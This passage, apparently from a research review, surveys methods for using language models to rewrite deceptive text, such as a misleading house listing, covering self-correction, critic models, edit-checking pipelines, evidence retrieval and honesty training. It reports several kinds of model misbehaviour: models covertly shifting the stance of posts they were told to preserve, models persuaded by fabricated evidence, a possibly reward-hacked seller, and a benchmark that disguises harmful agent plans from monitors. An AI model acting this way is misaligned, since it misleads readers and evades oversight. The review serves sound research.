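The same formula gives a break-even point for rewriting. Revision reduces the number of misleading passages only if their initial share is above:

> break-even share = damage rate ÷ (damage rate + repair rate)

If each round repairs 60% of misleading passages and makes 10% of honest ones misleading, the break-even share is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14%. The table shows what would happen to two collections of 1,000 passages if these rates stayed the same.

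| Rounds | Misleading passages, mostly honest collection | Misleading passages, worse collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 400 |
| 1 | 115 | 220 |
| 2 | 135 | 166 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 |
| 4 | 142 | 145 |

Both collections end up at about 143 misleading passages. Revision greatly improves the worse collection but nearly triples the number of misleading passages in the mostly honest one. In both, most of the change happens in the first two rounds. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that repeated self-correction settles into a stable state across a range of tasks. A stable result can still contain errors, so a lack of further changes is not good evidence that the text is honest.

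The rates probably won't stay constant. Revision tends to fix the easiest faults first, which would lower the repair rate in later rounds, and small losses of meaning can build up. On the manipulative web pages, for example, results were best in the third round.

The wording of the request also affects how much damage revision does. Zhang gave 11 models the same initial answers to reading questions and tried five revision prompts. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt that told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it lowered accuracy the least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change added more errors than corrections. An instruction to "make this less deceptive" also pushes the model to change its text.

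One solution is to revise only when revision is expected to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised and 86.0% with the classifier. But for another Qwen model, always revising raised accuracy on causal reasoning from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. A simpler version for rewriting is to skip the revision whenever the critique lists no problems.

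### Finding the fault and fixing it

Self-correction works better when a model can check its answer against explicit requirements. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, difficult reasoning questions and word games. On the logic puzzles, where a model could check each condition directly, revision removed an average of 66% of the errors. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning questions. The strongest model gained less on most tasks, possibly because it had less to correct or had checked its work before answering.

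One of the games, Codenames, is a little like rewriting for a reader, because a player must choose a clue that leads a partner to the right words. Four of the five models scored higher after revision, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, scored lower. Stav and colleagues did not test longer open-ended writing, but their results suggest that critique prompts should be as easy to check as possible. For example, "Does the listing give a distance for every claim about location?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is the listing honest?"

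*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays and legal questions, each with a checklist of about ten requirements on average. When the models had to find their own mistakes, five rounds of revision barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points, reaching 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth round. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

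That feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring, so it was unusually good. The result still suggests that these models could correct most problems once told what they were, and that finding the problems was the hard part. Newer models may be better at finding them. For the house listing, useful feedback would be "buyers still think the station is ten minutes away", which has to come from a reader test or someone who knows the facts.

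A model can also overlook a mistake because the mistake appears in its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same errors either into a model's answer or into the user's message. Across 14 models not specially trained to reason, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap.

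This problem shouldn't affect the first critique of an estate agent's listing, because the listing is someone else's text. It could affect later rounds, when the model criticises its own rewrite. A developer can avoid it by starting a new conversation and presenting the rewrite as the user's text. The benefit may be modest, because when Tsui did something similar with mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4–11% of them.

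### A different model as the critic

A second model can also write the critique. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors in total. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models.

A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a new conversation. The cheapest Gemini model did no better than Claude. But reviewers from different developers found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using models from different developers.

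A critic's ability seems to matter more than whether it is a different model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) summarises earlier code-repair experiments, in which the largest gains came from a stronger model repairing a weaker one's draft. Training a model as a critic may partly make up for its smaller size. In *RefCritic* (2025), strong models that criticised their own solutions to hard mathematics problems gained little or nothing over taking the most common of several answers. A 14-billion-parameter model trained as a critic produced small gains in nearly every test, including 1.5% for one larger model.

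Using several critics also passes more false alarms to the reviser. Song reports an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more real errors. If one critic correctly questions "close to the station" and another wrongly objects to "three-bedroom", a reviser that accepts both critiques will remove a fact along with the misleading phrase.

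## Pipelines that limit and check each edit

If a critic wrongly objects to "three-bedroom", a pipeline can stop the reviser from acting on the objection by giving each step a separate job and accepting an edit only if it passes a check. Telling the model to keep the meaning is simpler, but two studies from 2026 found that models often change it anyway.

### When models are told to keep the meaning

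*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on drafting or improving social media posts about 13 contested topics. The researchers, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For the improvement task, they used up to 200 posts from each side of six topics and collected five outputs for each of three wordings of the request. A group of five classifiers then scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

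The table shows how often a post changed sides, for a small open model and for the study's only proprietary model.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
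| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these changes are probably classifier errors. The classifiers were right about only 82% of the original posts on feminism. The researchers used only originals that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so if a classifier mislabelled a rewrite that kept the original stance, it counted as a change of sides. One request was also to make the post "more engaging", which invites heavier editing than a request to remove deception. But some of the changes are unmistakable. One post mocked worries about cracking ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B turned it into a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction.

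Smaller shifts are harder to catch. Gemma moved opinions significantly in one direction on every topic, even excluding the posts that changed sides. Llama 3.1 8B raised one mildly feminist post from 0.70 to 0.97. A check on that post alone might well pass the edit, so developers also need to look at the average shift across many texts. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, different models tended to push in similar directions, for example towards gun control and away from the death penalty. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulations of a social network, the eventual shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the model's average initial effect, which would be a concern for a browser tool with millions of users.

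A single rule in a prompt can slant a model's output. Researchers recreated a feature on X in which the model Grok explains posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. The gap was no longer significant when the researchers removed a guideline that mentioned "challenging mainstream narratives". A prompt for detecting or rewriting deceptive text could easily include a similar line.

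*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower requests on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models changed the essays more than the students' own revisions had, and in a more uniform direction. The models also saw an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes, and the measure of change doesn't separate meaning from style. But one edit clearly reversed the meaning. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

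### The steps of a pipeline

A pipeline for deceptive text could work as follows:

```
claims = list_claims(text)          # what the text states
faults = mark_faults(text, claims)  # exact words + the false belief

for each fault in faults:
    feedback = none
    repeat up to 3 times:
        edit = propose_edit(fault, feedback)   # old words -> new words
        draft = apply(edit, text)              # ordinary program, no model
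        problems = check(draft, claims, fault)
        if there are no problems:
            text = draft
            go to the next fault
        feedback = problems
    report fault as unresolved                 # original words stay

return text
```

The list of claims comes from the original text and stays fixed, so small losses can't build up from one edit to the next. The pipeline checks each edit separately, so it can reject a bad one and keep the good ones.

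Here is an invented run on the house listing, with no outside facts. The marking step flags "close to the station" and "refurbished kitchen".

| Marked phrase | Proposed edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "close to the station" | "ten minutes from the station" | Rejected: nothing supports the figure |
| | "near the station" | Rejected: buyers would still expect a short walk |
| | "which the agent calls close to the station without giving a distance" | Accepted |
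| "refurbished kitchen" | "kitchen" | Rejected: loses the fact that the work was done |
| | "refurbished kitchen (no date given)" | Accepted |

The result is "Spacious three-bedroom home, which the agent calls close to the station without giving a distance, with a refurbished kitchen (no date given)." This is clumsy and still omits the flood, but it keeps everything the agent stated and gives buyers a reason to ask questions. If the marking step had also flagged "three-bedroom", the check would have rejected any edit that deleted the number.

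The systems described below supply the parts of this pipeline. None of them was built to repair deceptive text, and none includes every step.

### Listing the facts first

In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind cleaned text that was too toxic or private to use as training data. For toxic text, they used a single prompt to have Gemini Pro 1.5 list any true facts, write a question and answer about each, and then rewrite the text inoffensively while keeping the facts. They also instructed the model not to add opinions or commentary.

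They ran this on 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. The average score from an automatic toxicity rater fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that the same model wrote from scratch. To test whether the cleaned messages kept the facts, they trained a smaller model on them and asked it 5,000 of the questions. It answered 92% correctly, more than before the training.

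The 92% figure may overstate how many facts survived, because the model that cleaned the messages also wrote the questions, so a fact it overlooked would not appear in the quiz. The smaller model probably also knew some of the answers already.

The first step has to change to work on deceptive text. A model asked for true facts might list "the house is close to the station", and the instruction to keep the facts would keep the misleading phrase in the rewrite. It is safer to record who said what, as in "the agent says the house is close to the station", and to treat the claim as unverified.

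Jiang and colleagues' work on private data also shows why the check has to suit the purpose of the edit. To hide who would be a fictional company's next chief executive, their model changed the name Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez. This protects privacy, but the same change would add a falsehood to a text meant to inform readers.

Their experiments also suggest a way to reduce over-editing. When every example in the prompt contained private data, adding more examples eventually made the models alter more harmless text. Using harmless text for half the examples reversed the effect. A prompt for marking deceptive phrases should likewise include honest listings left unmarked.

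The computation required could be a problem for large collections. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset once could take up to about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it. A pipeline with several calls per fault could take much more. Smaller models may be able to do some of the steps, since a small Gemini model trained on 10,000 examples outperformed Gemini Pro 1.5 at removing private data.

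### Limiting what the reviser can change

One way to limit an edit is to measure its size. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict that an AI agent's plan will end in wrongdoing. Phrases such as "presented as" revealed which plans were bad, so *PreAct-Bench* removed these cues but kept the plans' content.

The pipeline first used fixed rules to replace common cues. A model then rewrote each step in the neutral tone of a matching step from an honest plan. If the rewrite changed more than 25% of the text, the pipeline discarded it, marked the suspicious phrases and had the model replace only those. It measured the change by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length.

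The purpose was almost the opposite of repairing deception, because the plans were still bad and only became harder to recognise as bad. A pipeline that makes small changes to suspicious wording could likewise leave a house listing deceptive and make the deception harder to recognise.

A limit on edit size also works poorly for short texts. The listing has 11 words, so changing "three-bedroom" to "four-bedroom" alters 9% of them and would pass a 25% limit, but adding "the agent gives no distance" would exceed it. A better rule would allow fairly free editing inside the marked phrases and no editing outside them. An ordinary program can enforce that rule exactly.

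*UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the model write editing commands instead of rewriting the text itself. The system removes advertisements, menus and other clutter from web pages used as training data. A small model reads each page with numbered lines, and its commands can keep or remove the whole page, delete certain lines, replace certain words or insert a line. A fixed program carries out the commands, so text that no command covers stays the same. People can also read the commands to see what changed.

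A command to replace "close" can still change the wrong instance if the word appears twice in a line. Zhao and colleagues therefore included enough surrounding words in the training examples to identify a single place, and at run time the program discards replacements that are still ambiguous.

They also tested which commands were necessary by training language models on the cleaned pages and averaging their scores on ten benchmarks. The full set of commands scored 46.14, compared with 45.08 for uncleaned pages. With only word replacement and keeping or removing a whole page, the score was 44.91, slightly worse than no cleaning. These differences are small and concern clutter rather than deception, but a listing that needs to disclose a flood clearly requires insertion.

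The amount of editing should probably depend on the quality of the text. On roughly the best fifth of the pages, a version trained to leave more text alone scored 45.38, compared with 45.08 for leaving the pages uncleaned. A version that worked without written instructions and tended to edit more aggressively scored only 44.77 on those pages, but it did best on the rest. The differences are again small, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation that revision helps a mostly deceptive collection and can harm a mostly honest one.

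Commands control where the text changes, but they don't ensure that the new words are true. For example, a command to replace "close to" with "ten minutes from" would run even if the new claim were false.

### Checking for contradictions

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes a system that softens emotional wording in the news. One component scores how strongly a text expresses anger, fear and surprise, and another uses GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite it. The reader can choose a neutral version with or without an extra sentence of background.

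To check the meaning, Inoshita used an inference model, which reads two texts and decides how the second relates to the first. The original was the first text and the rewrite was the second. The model had three possible answers:

- **Entailment:** if the original is true, the rewrite is true.
- **Contradiction:** the two can't both be true.
- **Neutral:** the original neither guarantees the rewrite nor rules it out.

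The table gives the results for 800 news items.

| Result | Neutral version | With a background sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Neutral | 3.0% | 68.6% |
| Contradiction | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Fall in emotion score | 13.1% | 19.3% |

For deceptive text, the neutral results matter more than the contradiction rates, which look reassuring. The listing doesn't say how far away the station is, so "ten minutes from the station" should count as neutral, and a check for contradictions alone would miss the invented figure. The extra background sentences can't be confirmed from the original either, because they come from the model's general knowledge.

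To find lost facts, the pipeline has to check whether each claim in the original follows from the rewrite. An entailment check in the other direction would pass "A home with a kitchen", because it follows from the original listing despite leaving out almost everything in it.

Inoshita used the inference model only to measure the finished rewrites, but a pipeline could also use it to reject them. For world news, neutral rewriting had essentially no effect on the emotion score, because words such as "attack" reported what had happened. A pipeline that kept retrying until the score fell would eventually have to remove those facts.

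### Why similarity scores punish good repairs

A rewrite has to change the misleading implication but keep the accurate content. An overall similarity score can't check for this, because correcting a false impression lowers the score just as losing a fact does.

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) built a test of this problem with 500 rewrites. Each original sentence had one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. In one of these errors, a headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president became one about lunches with "the Brazilian first lady". People rated how well each rewrite kept the content, and the researchers compared these ratings with automatic scores.

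| Method | All rewrites | Removing toxicity | Making a request more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Similarity of numerical representations (cosine) | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style change to expect | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The figures are correlations with the human ratings, and for the toxic sentences word overlap tended to move in the opposite direction to those ratings. The test was designed to be difficult for similarity scores. On ordinary rewrites from earlier studies, one such score had an average correlation of 0.69, slightly better than Llama's 0.64. But repairs to deceptive text resemble the difficult cases, since a one-word change can create a falsehood and an honest repair may need a new clause.

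Telling a model judge which change to expect helps, but "less deceptive" is a vague description of a change. A claim-by-claim check is more specific:

1. List what the original states and what a reader would conclude from it.
2. Mark accurate and unverified statements "keep", including the writer's overall position. Mark false statements and false conclusions "change".
3. Check that the rewrite still supports every "keep" item.
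4. Check that a reader of the rewrite would no longer draw any "change" conclusion.
5. List the rewrite's own claims, and find support for each in the original's "keep" items or in the supplied facts.

The rewrite should have to pass every test. With an average score, several harmless phrases could make up for the wrong number of bedrooms.

Suppose the checker knows the walking time and the date of the kitchen. The table compares three rewrites:

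- **A:** "Spacious four-bedroom home close to the station, with a refurbished kitchen."
- **B:** "Spacious three-bedroom home near the station, with an updated kitchen."
- **C:** "Spacious three-bedroom home, 25 minutes' walk from the station, with a kitchen refurbished in 2012."

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that also appear in the original | 91% | 70% | 60% |
| Still says there are three bedrooms | No | Yes | Yes |
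| Still says the kitchen has been refurbished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No longer implies a short walk | No | No | Yes |
| No longer implies a recent kitchen | No | No | Yes |
| Supports every new claim | No | No | Yes |
| **Decision** | **Reject** | **Reject** | **Accept** |

Word overlap ranks the rewrites in exactly the wrong order. B fails the last test because it repeats "near the station", which the walking time contradicts. All three keep "spacious" because the checker has no floor area to compare it with. C passes even though it omits the flood, because the flood was not among the supplied facts.

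Model judges did better in the medical-notes experiment when they checked one fact at a time, which is a reason to expect this method to work better than a single overall verdict. But each extra test is another chance to reject a good edit by mistake. If each of the five tests wrongly fails a good edit 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the check will reject about 23% of good edits.

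Retries recover some of those edits, but they also give bad ones more chances to pass. If the check misses 10% of bad edits and the reviser proposes three bad ones in a row, the check has about a 27% chance of accepting one. Developers should therefore allow few retries, and could have a second model confirm any edit that passed only after a retry.

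## Supplying facts the text leaves out

The best rewrite in the previous section gave the correct walking time and kitchen date but still omitted the flood. A better prompt would not have helped, because two houses can have identical listings even if one flooded last winter and the other has never flooded. A reviser without outside facts receives the same text for both, so any prompt that makes it report a flood at the first house will make it report one at the second just as often.

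Demanding the missing fact can make the rewrite worse, because the model may invent it. If a prompt requires a sentence about flooding, the model may write "no history of flooding", much as GPT-4o invented subscription terms for the manipulative web pages.

Models also struggle to notice from the text alone that something is missing. In Yi's study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 correctly stated what readers would conclude from a message in 91% and 97% of cases, but their F1 scores for recognising omission as the main way the message misled were only 0.276 and 0.463. A reviser may therefore realise that buyers expect a dry house without having any reason to think the buyers are wrong.

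When the model knows the missing fact, the prompt can affect whether it mentions it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes models that correct a false claim when they see it alone but leave it uncorrected in a routine task whose instructions discourage extra comments. A rule against adding facts might have the same effect on a model rewriting a text, so the prompt should let the model report suspected errors separately from the rewrite.

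### Evidence-based revision

If the fact is in neither the text nor the model, the system has to look it up. For the house listing, it could work as follows:

1. Split the listing into separate claims.
2. Write down what a buyer would infer from them, including about important subjects the listing doesn't mention.
3. Turn each claim and inference into a neutral question, such as "Has this house flooded?"
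4. Search for evidence that answers the question.
5. Check whether the evidence contradicts the listing or supplies missing context.
6. Make the smallest edit that corrects the buyer's belief.
7. Cite the source and its date.

The table shows an invented run.

| Buyer's inference | Evidence | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| The station is a short walk away | A map gives 25 minutes | "25 minutes' walk from the station" |
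| The kitchen is recent | A building record dates the work to 2012 | "kitchen refurbished in 2012" |
| The house has not flooded | A council report lists flooding on the street last winter | "the council recorded flooding on this street last winter" |

The last edit mentions the street because the council report doesn't establish that water entered this particular house.

Most of these steps come from *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), a method for checking text written by language models. It had Google's PaLM model write questions about a passage, searched the web for each question and kept the most relevant snippet. PaLM edited the passage only if it judged that the snippet contradicted it. A program rejected very large edits, and the final text came with up to five snippets as evidence.

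On 150 answers to factual questions, revision raised the share of sentences fully supported by the evidence from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the revisions completely kept the original intent. An older editing model reached 48.3%, but only 16% of its revisions kept the intent, often because it cut the passage to one sentence.

The wording of the search also affected which article the researchers found. When they searched for the claim that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that agreed. When they searched with a neutral question about which state produces the most, they found a newer article that named South Carolina.

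RARR would probably miss the flood, because its questions covered what a passage stated. Gao and colleagues left implied claims to future work.

### Finding the omitted fact

Research on half-truths, which are accurate claims that mislead by leaving out something important, addresses this gap. *Beware of deception* (2023) describes an early system for detecting and rewriting half-truths. It gives the example of a statement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census. The statement omitted that the government would provide the gadgets.

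Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, developed a more systematic method called TRACER. Given a claim and a collection of evidence, it does the following:

1. Separate the evidence that the claim already includes from the evidence it omits.
2. Infer the conclusion that the claim encourages.
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion.
4. Ask whether the conclusion would become less likely if each assumption were false, and discard the assumptions that make no difference.
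5. Look through the omitted evidence for sentences that support or contradict the remaining assumptions.
6. Reconsider the verdict on the claim in light of those sentences.

One claim in the study was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". Bills had risen, but the claim encouraged readers to blame Obama's policies. TRACER found omitted evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president, and changed the verdict from true to half-true. In the house example, the conclusion might be that the house is ready to move into, which assumes it has no recent water damage.

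The researchers added TRACER to an existing fact-checking method and tested it on 2,000 political claims. With TRACER, the method found 66.8% of the half-truths, up from 37.9%. The share of its half-true labels that were correct barely changed, rising from 53.7% to 55.3%. The table shows the effect of adding each part.

| Method | F1 for half-truths | Average F1 for true, half-true and false |
|---|---|---|
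| Original fact-checking method | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| With the implied conclusion | 0.509 | 0.647 |
| With its assumptions as well | 0.612 | 0.617 |
| With the test of each assumption (full TRACER) | 0.605 | 0.657 |

Listing assumptions helped find half-truths but also caused more false alarms. Testing the assumptions removed many of those false alarms with almost no loss in half-truth detection.

TRACER had a big advantage, though, because its evidence came from fact-checkers' articles, so someone had already found the missing facts. In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR, a system that had to search about 42,000 documents and work from the 20 most relevant passages. One model argued for the claim, another looked for missing or selective evidence, and a third gave the verdict.

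With GPT-4o mini in all three roles, RADAR's F1 for half-truths was 0.565, compared with 0.415 for a single model using the same passages. With the fact-checkers' evidence, RADAR scored 0.611, so having to search lowered its score relatively little. But it needed to retrieve many passages, since in a smaller test with another model, F1 rose from 0.418 with one passage to 0.615 with 20. RADAR scored only 0.238 on a similar category in a second dataset, so the method may not work as well on other kinds of claims.

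A reviser can look in other coverage for facts that a news article leaves out. Li, Jian and Su (2026, *Latent Causal Void*) retrieved articles from the same period and had a model describe what each sentence in the original left out compared with each article. A reviser could use those descriptions directly. This approach would be less useful for text about a single house, which may have no other coverage.

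When an omission is simple, finding the missing fact is harder than adding it. In the headline study by Li and colleagues, missing background or conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading previews, and a few extra words could often fix them. A small model trained to explain such omissions corrected 75% of the misleading headlines from start to finish, far more than the untrained models did, but like them, it was given the full article. None of these studies tested the whole process of searching for an omitted fact, adding it to the text and measuring what readers then believed.

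### When the evidence is misleading

Evidence can also introduce errors. In a passage about a 1980s television series, RARR changed the network from NBC to MeTV because it had found a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, which was airing reruns.

*MisleadQA* (2026) measured how often this kind of evidence misleads models, using questions that six models had answered correctly without help. When the models also received a true statement that didn't apply to the question, they switched to the wrong answer it suggested 29% of the time on average. One model did so 73% of the time, and the others 16–26%. When the statement was false but seemed to apply, they switched 75% of the time on average. For the house, a true but inapplicable statement could be a report of flooding on a street with the same name in another town.

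Fabricated evidence is more dangerous because someone may have designed it to pass a check. For example, an agent could publish a page claiming that the house has never flooded. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5, with and without fabricated evidence that was hard to disprove. The evidence raised belief by an average of 93.0%. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to people seeking advice, often from cautious suggestions to riskier ones.

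As a remedy, the researchers had another model describe what the evidence was meant to make the reader believe, and put that warning before the evidence. This reduced belief by 8.4–40.9%, depending on the models. The most effective warnings lowered GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims to 2.81, still well above its rating without any evidence.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better judgement. The main results cover only false claims, so a warning that made models equally suspicious of genuine evidence would look just as successful. To show that the approach was feasible, Wan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could identify if the fabricated evidence supported the claim, and it was right about 99% of the time. But honest evidence can also support a claim, so this test doesn't show that the model can tell the two apart. For house listings, it is probably safer to search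 only official records and require a match on address and date.

### Deciding what to add

Every listing leaves out almost everything about the house. A search might turn up a flood in 1953, a burglary three streets away and a neighbour's planning dispute, each of which would interest some buyers. If the reviser added everything, the recent flood would be harder to notice. Listing only the bad facts could also make an ordinary house seem terrible.

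Models that look for omissions can easily judge a text too harshly. *Debating the Unspoken* reports that the debate sometimes changed a correct verdict of "true" to "half-true" over a minor point. The prompt in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which compares a news story with other coverage, tells the model that omissions "reflect intentional selective exclusion". This can lead to false accusations, because honest journalists also have to leave things out.

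A reasonable limit, suggested by TRACER's test, is to add a fact only if it would undermine a conclusion the text encourages. But TRACER's results give little evidence of how often it would flag honest text, because only 93 of the 2,000 claims were rated true. The published rates imply that it wrongly labelled about 219 claims half-true, so even if it mislabelled all 93 true claims this way, at least 126 of the errors must have been false claims.

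For listings, a developer could instead write a fixed list of facts to look up, such as flooding, floor area and major repairs. This would miss unusual problems, but the search would cover the same facts for every house and have a clear end.

### Silent corrections and visible notes

Adding a fact without marking the addition can also mislead readers about who disclosed it. If a browser tool inserts "the house flooded last winter" into the listing, the buyer learns about the flood but will probably think that the agent disclosed it. The buyer may then trust the agent's other claims more.

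The tool could instead leave the listing as it is and show a note beside it:

> **Added by your browser tool:** The council recorded flooding on this street last winter. The listing does not mention it. Ask the agent whether the house was affected. (Source: council flood report)

The buyer can check the source and see what the agent left out. But the misleading words are still there, and some buyers will read them and skip the note. Placing each note next to the phrase it corrects might help. An omission has no such phrase, so the flood note should probably go above the listing.

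Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, studied debunking texts written by a system of debating models. Its explanations were about as persuasive as those of human experts when its verdict was right, but they could reinforce people's misconceptions when it was wrong, even if people also saw an accurate explanation by a human. Buyers may therefore fail to recognise a mistaken note even if it links to a source.

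In Wan and colleagues' study, experts rated the warnings 4.22 out of 5 on average for usefulness to social media users. This rating is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether the warnings made anyone's beliefs more accurate. Neither study compared a visible note with a silent correction of the same text.

Without such a comparison, the choice should probably depend on who controls the text. An estate agent who asks for help with a draft can approve the added sentence and publish it as their own. A tool that works for the buyer should keep the agent's original words visible. In training data, the reviser can add the fact to the document but should name its source, or a model trained on the document may learn that estate agents routinely volunteer flood histories.

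## Training, steering and other substitutes for a rewriting prompt

The methods described so far all prompt a general-purpose model to work on a text. A developer could instead train a model to deceive less, train a small model only to edit, or read and alter a model's internal activity. The developer could also delete or label the text instead of rewriting it. Many of these options change how a model writes, so they can't fix a listing that an estate agent has already written.

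| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Can it treat someone else's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against deception | Known facts, a simulated reader, access to the model's parameters | How a model writes | Not directly |
| General honesty training | Examples of honest answers, access to the parameters | How truthfully a model reports what it knows | Not directly |
| Trained editor | Many pairs of faulty and repaired texts | The text | Yes |
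| Probe | Access to the model's internal activity | Nothing, since it only gives a score | Doubtful |
| Steering | Access to the model's internal activity | How a model writes while it is in use | Not directly |
| Separate honesty report | Extra training with its own reward | Adds a report on the model's own answer | Unknown |
| Deletion | A detector or a word list | Removes text | Yes |
| Refusal | A model that recognises a deceptive request | Prevents new text | No |
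| Label | A detector | Adds a warning | Yes |

### Training a simulated seller

Abdulhai and colleagues used their simulated house sale to train the seller as well as to test it. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 9,700 dialogue pairs. Their most successful version used reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. The seller, which has a private list of the house's true features, talks to a simulated buyer.
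2. Another model estimates the change in the buyer's beliefs, and the seller earns a higher reward for lower belief misalignment.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the seller's parameters so that replies with high rewards become more likely.

The table shows average scores, with standard deviations after the ± sign. Task reward measures the seller's success at the sales task.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
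|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before instruction tuning | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| Trained only for task reward | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning against deception | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |
| Llama 70B, prompted to be truthful | 0.45 ± 0.25 | 0.75 ± 0.19 |
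| Gemma 27B, prompted to be truthful | 0.45 ± 0.25 | 0.33 ± 0.15 |

The paper reports the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction. But the training started from the model in the first row, and the reduction from that model's score was about 74%. Both percentages are hard to interpret because the scores were rescaled. If the rescaling was linear, as in the earlier calculation, then 0.49 corresponds to a raw score of about −0.27 and 0.11 to about −0.84. Both sellers would then have brought buyers closer to the truth on average, and the trained one much closer.

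Task reward fell by about a quarter. This may have more to do with the training method than with honesty, because the seller trained only for task reward also scored 0.40. Honesty could still lower reward, since a buyer who knows a house's faults may not visit. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues roughly halved the misalignment score with almost no loss of reward, so a developer without the means for reinforcement learning might reasonably use fine-tuning alone.

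Without the truthfulness prompt, Llama 70B scored 0.67 and Gemma 0.48, so the prompt seemed to make one more misleading and the other less. The changes, 0.08 and 0.15, are small compared with the standard deviations between conversations, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. One passage of the paper also gives Llama's default score as 0.52 rather than 0.67. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that training works better than prompting, because the paper reports no results for an 8B model prompted to be truthful.

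Another weakness is that the reward and the test used the same measure, so the seller may have learned partly to score well with the model that estimated the buyer's beliefs. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), training against a lie detector can reduce deception under the right conditions, one of which is that the detector catches a large share of the lies.

In the experiment, training made a seller that knew the facts more likely to convey its list of features accurately, but a model reading someone else's listing has no such list.

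The same reward could in principle train a reviser to rewrite listings. The reward would depend on how accurate a simulated buyer's beliefs were after reading the rewritten listing. The developer would need the facts only for the training listings. The reviser would probably learn to mark vague distances and missing dates, but it couldn't learn which houses in new listings had flooded.

### General honesty training

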